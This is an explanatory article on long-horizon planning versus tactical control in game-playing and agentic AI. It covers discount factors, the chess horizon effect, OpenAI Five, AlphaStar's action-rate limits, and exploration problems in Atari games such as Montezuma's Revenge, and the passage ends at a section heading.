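# Long-horizon planning and short tactical control in game-playing and agentic AI

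## What counts as a long horizon, and what counts as tactics?

Researchers compare game-playing programs and AI agents on two abilities, long-horizon planning and tactical control. A system plans over a long horizon when it chooses actions for results that arrive hundreds or thousands of decisions later. Tactical control is choosing well among actions whose results arrive almost at once. Games suit the comparison because they have a clear winner and many require both abilities in the same match. In the 2010s, observers often thought that programs planned badly and won through fast, accurate tactics. Language-model agents later gave nearly the opposite impression, because they had learned the strategy of many games from text but handled real-time control poorly. They also lost track of long tasks.

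### Tactics and strategy

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Each player gathers minerals and gas, puts up buildings that produce units, raises an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) divides this work into two parts, using players' terms. Macromanagement, or "macro", covers the economy and other high-level decisions. Micromanagement, or "micro", is the fine control of individual units in a fight.

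In one illustration of micro, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to get close to strike. The Stalkers fire, step back out of reach and fire again while the Zealots chase them. Players call this kiting, and it works or fails within seconds. A macro decision in the same game might be to spend the first few hundred minerals on a second base instead of on soldiers. The army is then smaller for several minutes, and any benefit comes much later, when the extra income has produced a larger army and the two sides fight.

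Kiting is *tactical control*, which means choosing actions whose effects show within seconds or a few moves. The second base is *strategy*, a choice whose effects show only much later. Chess has the same division without any time pressure. A knight move that checks the king and attacks the queen is a tactic. The king has to get out of check first, so the knight takes the queen on the next turn, and a player can calculate the sequence to the end. Accepting two pawns on the same file, where neither can protect the other, is a strategic concession. It creates no immediate threat, but the weakness is usually permanent and may decide an endgame thirty moves later.

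Long-horizon planning and tactics differ in degree, and each depends on the other. For example, a player can kite only with Stalkers that the economy has paid for. Researchers can still test tactics separately. Samvelyan and colleagues built battles in which both armies start on the map and players construct nothing. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released seven small *StarCraft II* exercises alongside the full game. The standard learning methods of that year reached roughly novice level on the exercises but made no significant progress on the full game. Length alone may not explain the gap, since the full game also has many more kinds of action and a less informative score.

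### Horizon, clock time, context and memory

The *horizon* of a task is the number of dependent decisions between its start and its completion. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, treats it as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which system attempts the task. Building a piece of software in a thousand steps may well involve a long horizon, but answering a thousand separate quiz questions does not, because a wrong answer to one question has no effect on the next.

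The number of decisions also depends on what the environment accepts as a single action. To move a unit in StarCraft II, a person presses a key, may hold down another, and then clicks on the map. The interface that Vinyals and colleagues built accepts all of that as one action, so the same manoeuvre takes the program fewer actions than it takes a person.

Clock time is a poor guide to horizon. A correspondence chess game can last a year and a blitz game less than ten minutes, yet in both each player may make about forty moves. Vinyals and colleagues let their programs act once every eight frames of StarCraft II, which they put at about 180 actions a minute, a reasonable pace for an intermediate human player. At that pace, a ten-minute game contains about 1,800 actions. Not all of them depend on one another, but the horizon is probably still far longer than that of the year-long chess game.

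A long horizon is also different from long context and long-term memory. People confuse it with both, but each of the three can vary without the others. Chen and colleagues separate them by what each is a property of. Long context is a property of the model, and means how much text or other input it can attend to in one pass. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information available at one step or session remains available at a later one.

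A chess game is a long task, but a model can play it with a short context. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a neural network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project. BT4's input sequence has 64 places, one for each square of the board, and this length stays the same throughout the game. By contrast, a model that reads a 300-page contract to answer one question needs a long context but makes only one decision.

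Long-term memory is also distinct from a long horizon. An assistant that stores a user's preferred language and applies it in later, unrelated chats has long-term memory, even though none of those chats is a long task. A model with a huge context window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. How much memory a long task requires depends on how much of the relevant information stays visible. A chess board shows nearly everything a player needs to choose the next move. StarCraft II hides the parts of the map where a player has no units, so a player who scouted the enemy base four minutes ago has to remember what was there.

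METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a related measure called the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike horizon in the sense above, it is a property of the model rather than the task.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the best-known game programs, is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the program observes the game and chooses an action using its *policy*, a rule for picking actions based on observations. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. The game then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the starting position to a win, a loss or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over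 an episode tends to rise.

The designer decides what earns reward. Vinyals and colleagues offered two versions for StarCraft II. In the first, the program receives 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and only when the game ends. The second uses the game's own running score, which counts resources, upgrades, units and buildings, so it changes throughout play. The score provides feedback much earlier, but it tracks winning, which is what a player wants, only to some extent.

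Most methods also count a late reward for less than an early one. They multiply it by a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, once for each step of delay. If r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the program learns to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward t steps away thus carries the weight γᵗ. As *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out, the choice of γ fixes a distance far beyond which rewards hardly count. The half-life of the weight is a convenient way to express that distance. Setting γʰ equal to ½ and solving for h gives

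h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ) ≈ ln 2 / (1 − γ),

where the approximation holds because ln(1/γ) is very close to 1 − γ when γ is close to 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* arrives at the same exact expression by a different route, looking for the step after which all later weights together make up half of the total. With this form of discounting the two definitions coincide.

| Discount factor γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life at 180 actions a minute |
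|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 | just under 4 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | about 39 minutes |

Suppose a program makes a good building decision at the start of a ten-minute game, and that decision helps it win 1,800 actions later. In training, the win's contribution to the value of that decision is discounted to about 17% of its full size with γ = 0.999, and to roughly one part in seventy million with γ = 0.99. A program with the lower setting can still learn to kite, because the reward for kiting arrives within the half-life. But training gives it almost no signal to learn the building decision unless some nearer reward happens to favour it. The discount factor is a setting of the learning method, so changing it does not change the horizon of the game.

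### Language-model agents

A language model on its own takes in text, often with images, and produces a continuation. When engineers run it in a loop, it becomes an *agent*, a model that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives the results. For example, when a model plays a role-playing game on a console, software captures the screen and sends the image to the model with the goal and some notes from earlier. The model replies with a line of reasoning and the name of a button. The software presses the button, sends back the new screen, and repeats the process for thousands of rounds.

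That surrounding software is the *harness*, or scaffold. Besides the loop itself, Chen and colleagues include the protected space in which the model's tools run, the code that stores and retrieves notes, and the logic that retries after an error. In reinforcement-learning terms, the model acts as the policy. Its weights normally stay fixed during a task, so any information it carries from one step to the next must be in its input or in the harness's notes.

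The *context window* is the amount of text or images that the model can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each round of the game adds 1,000 tokens and the window holds 200,000, the full record fits for 200 rounds. After that, the harness has to drop or shorten part of the record, or move it into notes that the model can read later. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish three places where a system can carry a long task: inside one context window, in a harness that keeps a single attempt going beyond the window, or in skills and records that last from one task to the next.

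The survey reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A score on a long task therefore measures the model and harness together, and Chen and colleagues list determining how much each contributes among the field's open measurement problems.

### Long games and short plans

A long game does not always require a long plan. A StarCraft player who comes out slightly ahead in every skirmish may eventually destroy the opponent's army without planning beyond the current fight. A chess player who never looks more than two moves ahead beats an opponent who regularly leaves pieces unprotected. In both cases the horizon is long, but repeatedly choosing the best short-term move is good enough.

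Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how often something like this happens. They collected 155 environments commonly used to test reinforcement learning: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the procedurally generated Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. For each one they enumerated every reachable state, in some cases more than 100 million, to calculate the best possible play exactly. They then compared it with the very simple rule of taking whichever action has the highest average total reward if every later action is random.

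The simple rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. Whether it was optimal also helped predict where learning succeeds. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The rule does take the distant future into account, since its averages run to the end of the episode. What it leaves out is any plan for the player's own later moves. It fails where a good move pays only if the right moves follow. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in three looks terrible on average if random moves come next. To find it, a player needs *look-ahead*, which means choosing an action by considering the states that would follow it. The "effective horizon" in the paper's title is roughly the number of steps of such look-ahead that a player must search before random play becomes a good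 enough guide to the rest. (Both of the papers on discounting above use the same phrase for the reach of γ, which is a different quantity.)

With three actions available at each of 200 steps, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences, and in the worst case a learner has to try a large share of them. Laidlaw and colleagues proved bounds that grow exponentially with the effective horizon instead of the full length of the task, and in most of their environments the effective horizon was much shorter.

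Their environments were deterministic and short, at 10 to 200 steps, and the team had shortened some of them to keep the tables manageable. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness by making the game sometimes repeat the previous action, and the simple rule still came close to optimal in more than half of the cases. These results show that the number of steps in a game doesn't measure how much planning it requires, but they don't show how much of a StarCraft match, with its thousands of steps and adapting opponent, such a simple rule could handle.

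For this reason, match results alone cannot show whether a system plans, even in chess, where planning seems indispensable. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which its developers class as grandmaster level, without any explicit search during play. It estimates the value of each legal move in the current position and plays the best one. Its training data consisted of about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that does search ahead. Much of the calculation was therefore done before the first game, and an opponent could not distinguish this from calculation during play. The network could also still be working through later positions internally, even though it runs no search program.

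To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need evidence beyond the score, such as positions in which the attractive short-term move loses, or matches in which the program is not allowed to act faster than a person. The same caution applies to AlphaStar, which beat professional players at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which beat professionals at the team game Dota 2.

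## Did the programs that beat professional players win by tactics or by strategy?

The belief that programs win by tactics and are weak at strategy comes from chess, where it was largely true for several decades. Chess programs were weak at strategy because of how they searched. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar do not search that way, so applying the belief to them requires separate evidence.

### The horizon effect in chess

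A traditional chess program tries the legal moves, then the replies to each one, then the replies to those, until it reaches a set depth, measured in plies (moves by one side). It scores each final position with a formula that adds up material, king safety, pawn structure and similar features. It then works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

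Such a program rarely misses a tactic within its search depth, but it accounts for later events only if the formula happens to reflect them. If the program searches 10 plies ahead and the opponent's plan takes 12 to 20 to work, the program may not respond until it is too late. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, described this problem in the 1970s as the *horizon effect*, where the horizon is the limit of the program's search, not the length of the game.

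The effect can also make a program lose material unnecessarily. Suppose one of its bishops is trapped and the opponent will capture it at ply 10. The program can first attack the enemy queen with a pawn, and the opponent takes the pawn. Those two moves delay the loss of the bishop to ply 12, outside the search, so the program counts only the loss of the pawn. On its next turn, the bishop's capture is back at ply 10, and the program may give up another pawn for the same reason. Designers reduced the problem by searching further along captures and checks, but this helped little against a slow plan that contains neither.

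Strong players developed an anti-computer style to exploit the weakness. They avoided traps and open fights, where the program calculated better, and collected small lasting advantages that would decide an endgame. They also kept pieces on the board, because exchanges reduce the number of legal moves and let the program search deeper in the same time.

Top players had mixed results against chess programs. Garry Kasparov chose unusual, passive openings in his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, partly to take the program out of its library of stored openings. He lost the match and later wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he had also been playing "anti-Kasparov chess". Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002.

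Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They judge a move by the average result of many sampled continuations. This tends to suit slow plans, but it can miss a trap that depends on one precise sequence. Weak strategy was therefore a limitation of fixed-depth search rather than of computers in general. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar pick each action directly from a neural network, without an explicit search, though researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks that also run no search. The two programs have no fixed search depth for opponents to exploit, so any limit on their planning has to come from training or from the network itself.

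### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one "hero". A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Heroes earn gold by killing computer-controlled soldiers, enemy heroes and defensive towers, and spend it on items that make them stronger. Fights between heroes often last only seconds. Strategy includes deciding which hero should collect the gold, when to avoid a fight and which tower to attack next.

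Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe OpenAI's Dota 2 system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 7.5 decisions a second, or about 20,000 in a 45-minute match. By their count, a game of Go usually takes about 150 moves. Five copies of one network control the five heroes. Most of the network is an LSTM, which carries an internal state from each step to the next and so gives the program a memory of the match.

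The network learned by playing against its current version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues also tested. Team members who knew the game added to the reward for winning with signals for events such as deaths and the collection of resources, and Berner and colleagues found these additions important for training.

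The planning horizon this training could reach depended on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.998, the half-life of a reward is 346 steps, or about 46 seconds at 7.5 decisions a second. With γ = 0.9997, it is about 2,310 steps, or just over 5 minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the program's setting as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, for a half-life of nearly 10 minutes.

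| Discount factor γ | Half-life | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 0.2% |
| 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

At the lowest setting, an opening decision gets almost no credit for the win. Even at the highest setting, the win counts for only 4% of its full value, so the program relies heavily on nearer rewards to learn early decisions. Gold earned in the fifth minute may buy an item that helps destroy a tower in the twelfth, and the program can learn that connection without linking it directly to the end of the match.

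Berner and colleagues tested whether the longer reach made a difference. They measure reach as the duration of one step divided by 1 − γ, which is about 1.44 times the half-life. They took a skilled agent trained with a reach of 180 seconds and continued training several copies, one at 180 seconds and the others with different reaches. A longer reach raised the win rate against the starting agent, with shrinking gains up to the longest settings they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. If winning depended only on the next fight, giving more weight to events many minutes away should not have helped. The experiment is therefore evidence against a purely tactical explanation, but it does not show whether the program forms plans or has learned habits that help later.

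### OpenAI Five's matches

On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Choosing heroes is a strategic decision made before any fighting starts, and in this game the program's control during play did not make up for a poor choice.

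Later that month the program lost two games at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, held that year in Vancouver. It lost the first to paiN Gaming, a team already out of the tournament, which OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* describes as one of the top 18 in the world. That game lasted 52 minutes, according to Synced (2018). The program lost the second game to Big God, a Chinese team.

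These losses fit the description "superhuman tactics, ordinary strategy" better than any other result in OpenAI Five's record. The trade site Packt Hub reported that the program killed more heroes than its opponents but had no cohesive strategy and wasted chances to gather resources. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* explains that kill counts can be misleading because gold buys the upgrades that strengthen a team, and repeatedly killing a weak supporting hero earns less than killing one of the opponents' most important heroes. Both human teams also found time to trap the program's heroes in situations they could not escape.

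Two games are a small sample, and the reports come from journalists. But Berner and colleagues, who built the program, describe a similar pattern. Early in training, it tended to seek large group fights rather than accumulate resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if it fell behind it could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. In August 2018 the training run was less than two months old.

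By April 2019 the program had started to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with a line-up aimed at what they thought were the program's weaknesses, including how it handled early ambushes and randomness. The line-up did not work, and both games were one-sided.

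OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 of the 3,193 teams that took part. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some right after the choice of heroes. Excluding those games, it still won 99.0%. If the program had a serious strategic weakness that ordinary players could find and exploit, it would probably have lost more often.

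OpenAI Five's matches left out part of Dota 2's strategy. The program supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts written by the developers fixed the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, so the network did not have to make the strategic choice of what to buy. The results show strong strategy in moving around the map, sharing resources and timing attacks, but they are weaker evidence about long-term investment.

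### What Raiman and colleagues decoded

Raiman and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in the LSTM's internal state. They trained small separate networks, called decoders, to predict future events from that state, such as which enemy building a hero would attack or which part of the map it would reach. The decoders had no influence on how the program played.

The team measured the predictions on 1,000 games of self-play and then examined the two games against OG. The program's internal state contained usable information about objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or roughly 225 to 675 decisions. Objectives could be predicted correctly further ahead in later versions of the program than in versions from the start of training. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the heroes were about to carry it out.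 In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower near the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

A minute and a half is far too long for a reflex, so the result makes it hard to call the program purely tactical. That span is still a small fraction of a 45-minute match, though the method may explain some of this limit. Raiman and colleagues trained the decoders on labels that shrink the further away an event is, halving about every 83 seconds of play if each label step is one decision. A goal ten minutes away would barely affect these labels, whether or not the network represented it.

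It is also hard to call the decoded information a plan because the decoders could predict what the enemy team would attack, and those attacks are not part of the program's own plan. A network could forecast attacks by either side by tracking where heroes are moving and which towers are weak. To show that the state works as a plan, researchers would have to alter the part that encodes an objective and check whether the heroes go somewhere else. Raiman and colleagues did not report such a test.

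### Reaction time in Dota 2

OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while a typical human takes about 250 to react to something visible. Berner and colleagues treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2, since each player controls only one hero. The program's slight advantage in reaction time is too small to explain a 2–0 win by itself.

The average does not reflect the program's other advantages. Its reaction delay was constant, whereas a person reacts more slowly to a surprise while watching something else. At every step it received all the available information as about 16,000 exact values, while a human has to click around the map to find some of that information. Its five heroes also ran on identical networks with nearly identical inputs, which may make coordination easier than it is for five people. Berner and colleagues do not believe that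 the differences in information significantly bias the comparison with humans, but they did not run a match in which the program had to look around the map as a person does.

Their comments on OpenAI Five's playing style suggest that tactical precision did contribute to its wins. The final version was very good at judging when a hero close to death could still attack, whereas human players tend to retreat in that situation. OpenAI Five seems to have combined better-than-human fighting with strategy good enough to beat the world champions in a restricted version of the game.

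### AlphaStar's first matches and the dispute over action rates

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. In December 2018 it played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019 in *AlphaStar*. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map. TLO normally competes as a different race.

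In its announcement, DeepMind attributed the wins to better strategic and tactical decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its average reaction time was 350 milliseconds. Critics objected that averages hide what happens in a battle. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of *effective* actions sometimes exceeded those of both players.

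Bursts of rapid actions matter because a few seconds of fighting can decide a match. A player who withdraws every damaged unit just before it dies keeps more of their army than an opponent who saves only half of them. With enough of that control, a program can win despite poor decisions about what to build, using an army that an ordinary player would lose with. Many of a person's several hundred actions a minute are also repeated key presses, while a program can make each action a different, exact command.

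Another point of dispute was that AlphaStar received a list of all visible units on the whole map, as if it were playing with the view zoomed out. A human sees only one part of the map in detail and has to move the camera. The Escapist, a games magazine, argued that the terms overwhelmingly favoured the program, despite the claim that it had played without game restrictions.

DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and it became almost as strong on the company's internal leaderboard. This is reasonable evidence that the zoomed-out view was not essential. It does not support the rest of DeepMind's claim, because only the view changed and the new version could still act in bursts. The leaderboard also rated agents by their games against other agents, which may not exploit the same weaknesses as a human would.

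MaNa then beat a camera prototype that had trained for seven days in a live exhibition game. He repeatedly flew a transport to AlphaStar's base and dropped a couple of units there. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army home, and MaNa picked up the units and left. While the army went back and forth, MaNa built a force that could win the decisive fight.

Going back to defend was reasonable each time, because units inside a base kill workers and damage the economy. Repeating it became a serious error, which a few permanent defenders could have prevented. MaNa's tactic resembles the old anti-computer chess, in which each of the program's choices looks sound in the short term while its position slowly gets worse. This was one game against a partly trained prototype, so it shows only that this version had the weakness. OpenAI (2019) noted that, before the match with OG, both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar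 had beaten good professionals in private but lost their live professional matches.

### AlphaStar under tighter limits

In November 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported results for a new version of AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They had agreed the program's limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, the game's maker.

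| | December 2018 matches | 2019 online games |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | average 277 a minute, with bursts above both professionals | at most 22 different actions in any 5 seconds |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | about 110 ms to process and act, plus an average wait of 370 ms between observations |
| View | all visible units on the map | a movable camera, plus an overview map |
| Races and maps | one race, one map | all three races, four maps |
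| Opponents | two professionals | anonymous matches with ordinary online players |

A separate agent for each race played 30 final games on Blizzard's matchmaking system. The agents earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings were above those of 99.8% of ranked players and within Grandmaster, the highest league. The agents averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players, and their peak rates were also lower.

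AlphaStar was still below the top players. TLO's rating was 6,336, and by Blizzard's formula for converting ratings into probabilities, he would have won about 54% of games against the Protoss agent. The year before, he had lost 5–0 to the less restricted version. These results suggest that the looser conditions helped the earlier program, but they aren't directly comparable, because he played those five games with an unfamiliar race and his rating presumably reflects his usual one.

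Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits in a simplified setting, with one race and one map. Stricter limits made the agents considerably weaker. That result alone doesn't show that tactics were responsible, because a StarCraft player also needs actions to construct buildings and train units. Surprisingly, looser limits also made the agents weaker. The team tentatively suggests that an agent with more actions spends its training refining its control of units and learns less varied strategies. Each agent had a fixed amount of training, so the extra speed might have become an advantage in a longer run.

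Older StarCraft programs support the same conclusion, because speed alone had not made them strong players. For years before AlphaStar, some carried out tens of thousands of actions a minute or observed the entire map at once, yet none had beaten even a strong casual player.

### Where AlphaStar's strategy came from

Much of AlphaStar's strategy came from human players. Before reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained the network to imitate human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone produced agents that rated above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, the team penalised the network for departing too far from the human play it had learned to imitate, and often rewarded it for following the opening and unit choices of a recorded game. Vinyals and colleagues found that this human data was critical to AlphaStar's final performance.

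In *AlphaStar*, a thesis on the system he helped to develop, Choi (2020) gives an example of why. Banshees are aircraft that can raid an opponent who has poor air defences. To use them well, a player has to scout the opponent, construct several buildings in order, produce the aircraft, research the ability that makes them invisible, and then attack and retreat at the right moments. Leaving out any step is worse than never attempting the plan. A program that tries random variations therefore almost never finds the whole sequence, but it can improve its aim or its retreats a little at a time.

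The phrase "ordinary strategy" is partly right about where AlphaStar's plans came from, but less accurate about what training did with them. After imitation, the agents played in a "league" where some opponents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to withstand them. The main reward was the result of the game, with no discount, so a victory counted fully towards the first decision. The agents also received rewards for following human openings. In 44 days they rose from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%, and their mix of units changed. Better fighting could explain some of that rise, and the ratings do not separate it from better strategy.

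Professional players disagreed about the quality of AlphaStar's decisions. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised the team, found its play so unusual that he wondered how many of the game's possibilities professionals had explored. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the leading British player, thought AlphaStar often failed to make the most efficient strategic choices. Another professional, Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, was impressed but pointed to a game it lost to an unusual all-aircraft army.

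TLO, who advised on the limits and is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, described the new version's control as excellent and precise but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also said it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places, which he considered more human than the January version.

### What the limits left out

The limit of 22 actions in 5 seconds equals 264 a minute. It restrains long bursts, but if it is only a count, it would still permit all 22 actions within a single second. It also ignores the quality of the actions. A human's 22 actions may include misplaced clicks, whereas a program can use each action to give a different, precise order.

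AlphaStar's camera view also only partly matched a human player's. The agent could select any group of its units, wherever they were, and could aim at places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. Its input listed details that humans have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit and the time until it could fire again. Delays sometimes put the agent at a disadvantage, because it decided in advance when to observe next, occasionally several seconds later, and so could react late to a surprise. According to TLO, the agent did not appear to exploit its extra abilities.

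The limits therefore make it less likely that AlphaStar won through speed, but they don't make its tactics equal to a human's, and no limit of this kind can measure strategy directly. In an online discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, one commenter considered the argument that a player with better control needs less long-term planning than two evenly matched humans do. The commenter added that the same is true of any strong player who meets a beginner. The strong player can still plan, but a game against a weak opponent doesn't test that ability.

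A better test is to let opponents play the program again with a plan designed to beat it. AlphaStar's ratings come from anonymous games in which few opponents knew they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agent through repeated play. MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar when he beat the prototype. OpenAI's public games came closer to this test because teams could play again and share what they had learned, and 29 teams beat OpenAI's program over four days.

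## Why is it hard to learn from a reward that comes late?

A late reward creates two separate difficulties. A program has to reach the reward at least once before it can learn anything from it, which is called *exploration*. It also has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the reward, which is called *credit assignment*. OpenAI Five's developers helped it learn from late rewards by adding rewards for events along the way, and AlphaStar had help from first imitating human games.

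Suppose a game gives a reward only after one particular sequence of k actions, with b choices at each step. A program that acts at random completes the sequence with probability b⁻ᵏ. With 4 choices at each of 20 steps, that is about 1 in 1.1 × 10¹². Atari programs usually make 15 decisions a second, and at that rate the first success would take about 46,000 years on average. Real games are usually easier because many different sequences lead to the same place, but the chance of succeeding by luck still tends to fall very quickly as the required sequence gets longer.

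Credit assignment can be hard even when every game ends with a reward. Suppose a better opening decision raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. The program observes only wins and losses, which also depend on everything that happens later. After n games with each opening, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). The true difference of 0.01 is twice that error only when n reaches 20,000. A signal that arrived before later play added variation could reveal the difference in far fewer games. Lowering the discount factor γ reduces this noise, but it also shrinks the late reward the program is supposed to learn from.

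### Three Atari games

Atari 2600 games make a good comparison because researchers can run one method on dozens of them. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned 49 games from the screen and the score, with the same design and settings for each. It estimates how much discounted reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random to explore. DQN scored far above human level on games of quick reactions, such as the bat-and-ball game Breakout, but about zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

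In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a maze of underground rooms. To reach a key in the first room, the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull, and loses a life by falling or touching the skull. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists the game among those in which a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. DQN's random actions almost never earned those points, so it had almost no rewards to learn from.

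In the game Skiing, the player steers downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The game gives its only reward at the end, based on that time. Even a random player finishes and receives a score, but the score doesn't show which gates the player missed.

The contrast appears in the scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues collected for their own program, Agent57, and for MuZero, another DeepMind program. MuZero learns a model of each game and uses it to search ahead.

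| Game | Main difficulty | Random play | Average human | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | quick control | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 790 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | exploration | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 9,352 |
| Skiing | credit assignment | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −4,203 |

MuZero scored about 28 times as much as the average human at Breakout, but it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than random play on Skiing. Searching ahead did not help it on those two games, probably because it learned its model and its estimates from experience that contained little useful information about reward.

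### How Go-Explore solved the exploration problem

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blame two weaknesses of earlier exploration methods. A program may forget how to get back to a promising place, or the random actions it takes to explore may knock it off course on the way there. Their method, Go-Explore, therefore separates returning from exploring:

1. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse greyscale image and treats screens with the same image as one "cell".
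2. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has visited less often.
3. It returns there by loading a saved state of the game.
4. It takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it moves in a consistent direction.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to an old cell if the new route scores higher or is shorter.

Saving progress avoids most of the exponential growth in attempts. In the 20-step example, suppose the program can save after 10 correct steps. Each half then takes about 4¹⁰, or roughly a million, attempts on average, so the whole sequence takes about two million instead of a trillion. The program doesn't need a reward at the halfway point, as long as it can recognise that the place is new. In practice it also saves many useless places, which reduces the gain.

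The stored routes are fixed lists of button presses, which fail if the game responds slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy on these routes. Training starts near the end of a route, and the starting point moves back as the policy improves. During training, the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under similar conditions.

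This took 30 billion frames of play, or about 16 years at the game's normal 60 frames a second. The second phase used recordings from ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each, and training the policy took another 10 billion frames.

The average score rose sharply to 1,731,645 when Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by room, position, level and keys held instead of by coarse images. The human world record was 1.2 million, which also shows that the "average human" score is a low standard.

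A human player cannot reload the game a million times. The team also built a version that does not reload and has to play its way back to a cell. Sending its network straight to a distant cell worked poorly, so they gave it the cells along the stored route as intermediate goals, one after another. This version averaged 97,728 points with the hand-designed cells, which shows that reloading is not essential, although the result still relied on people choosing which features of the game mattered.

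The team saw the same problem with a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy.

### Agent57 and the cost of a distant reward

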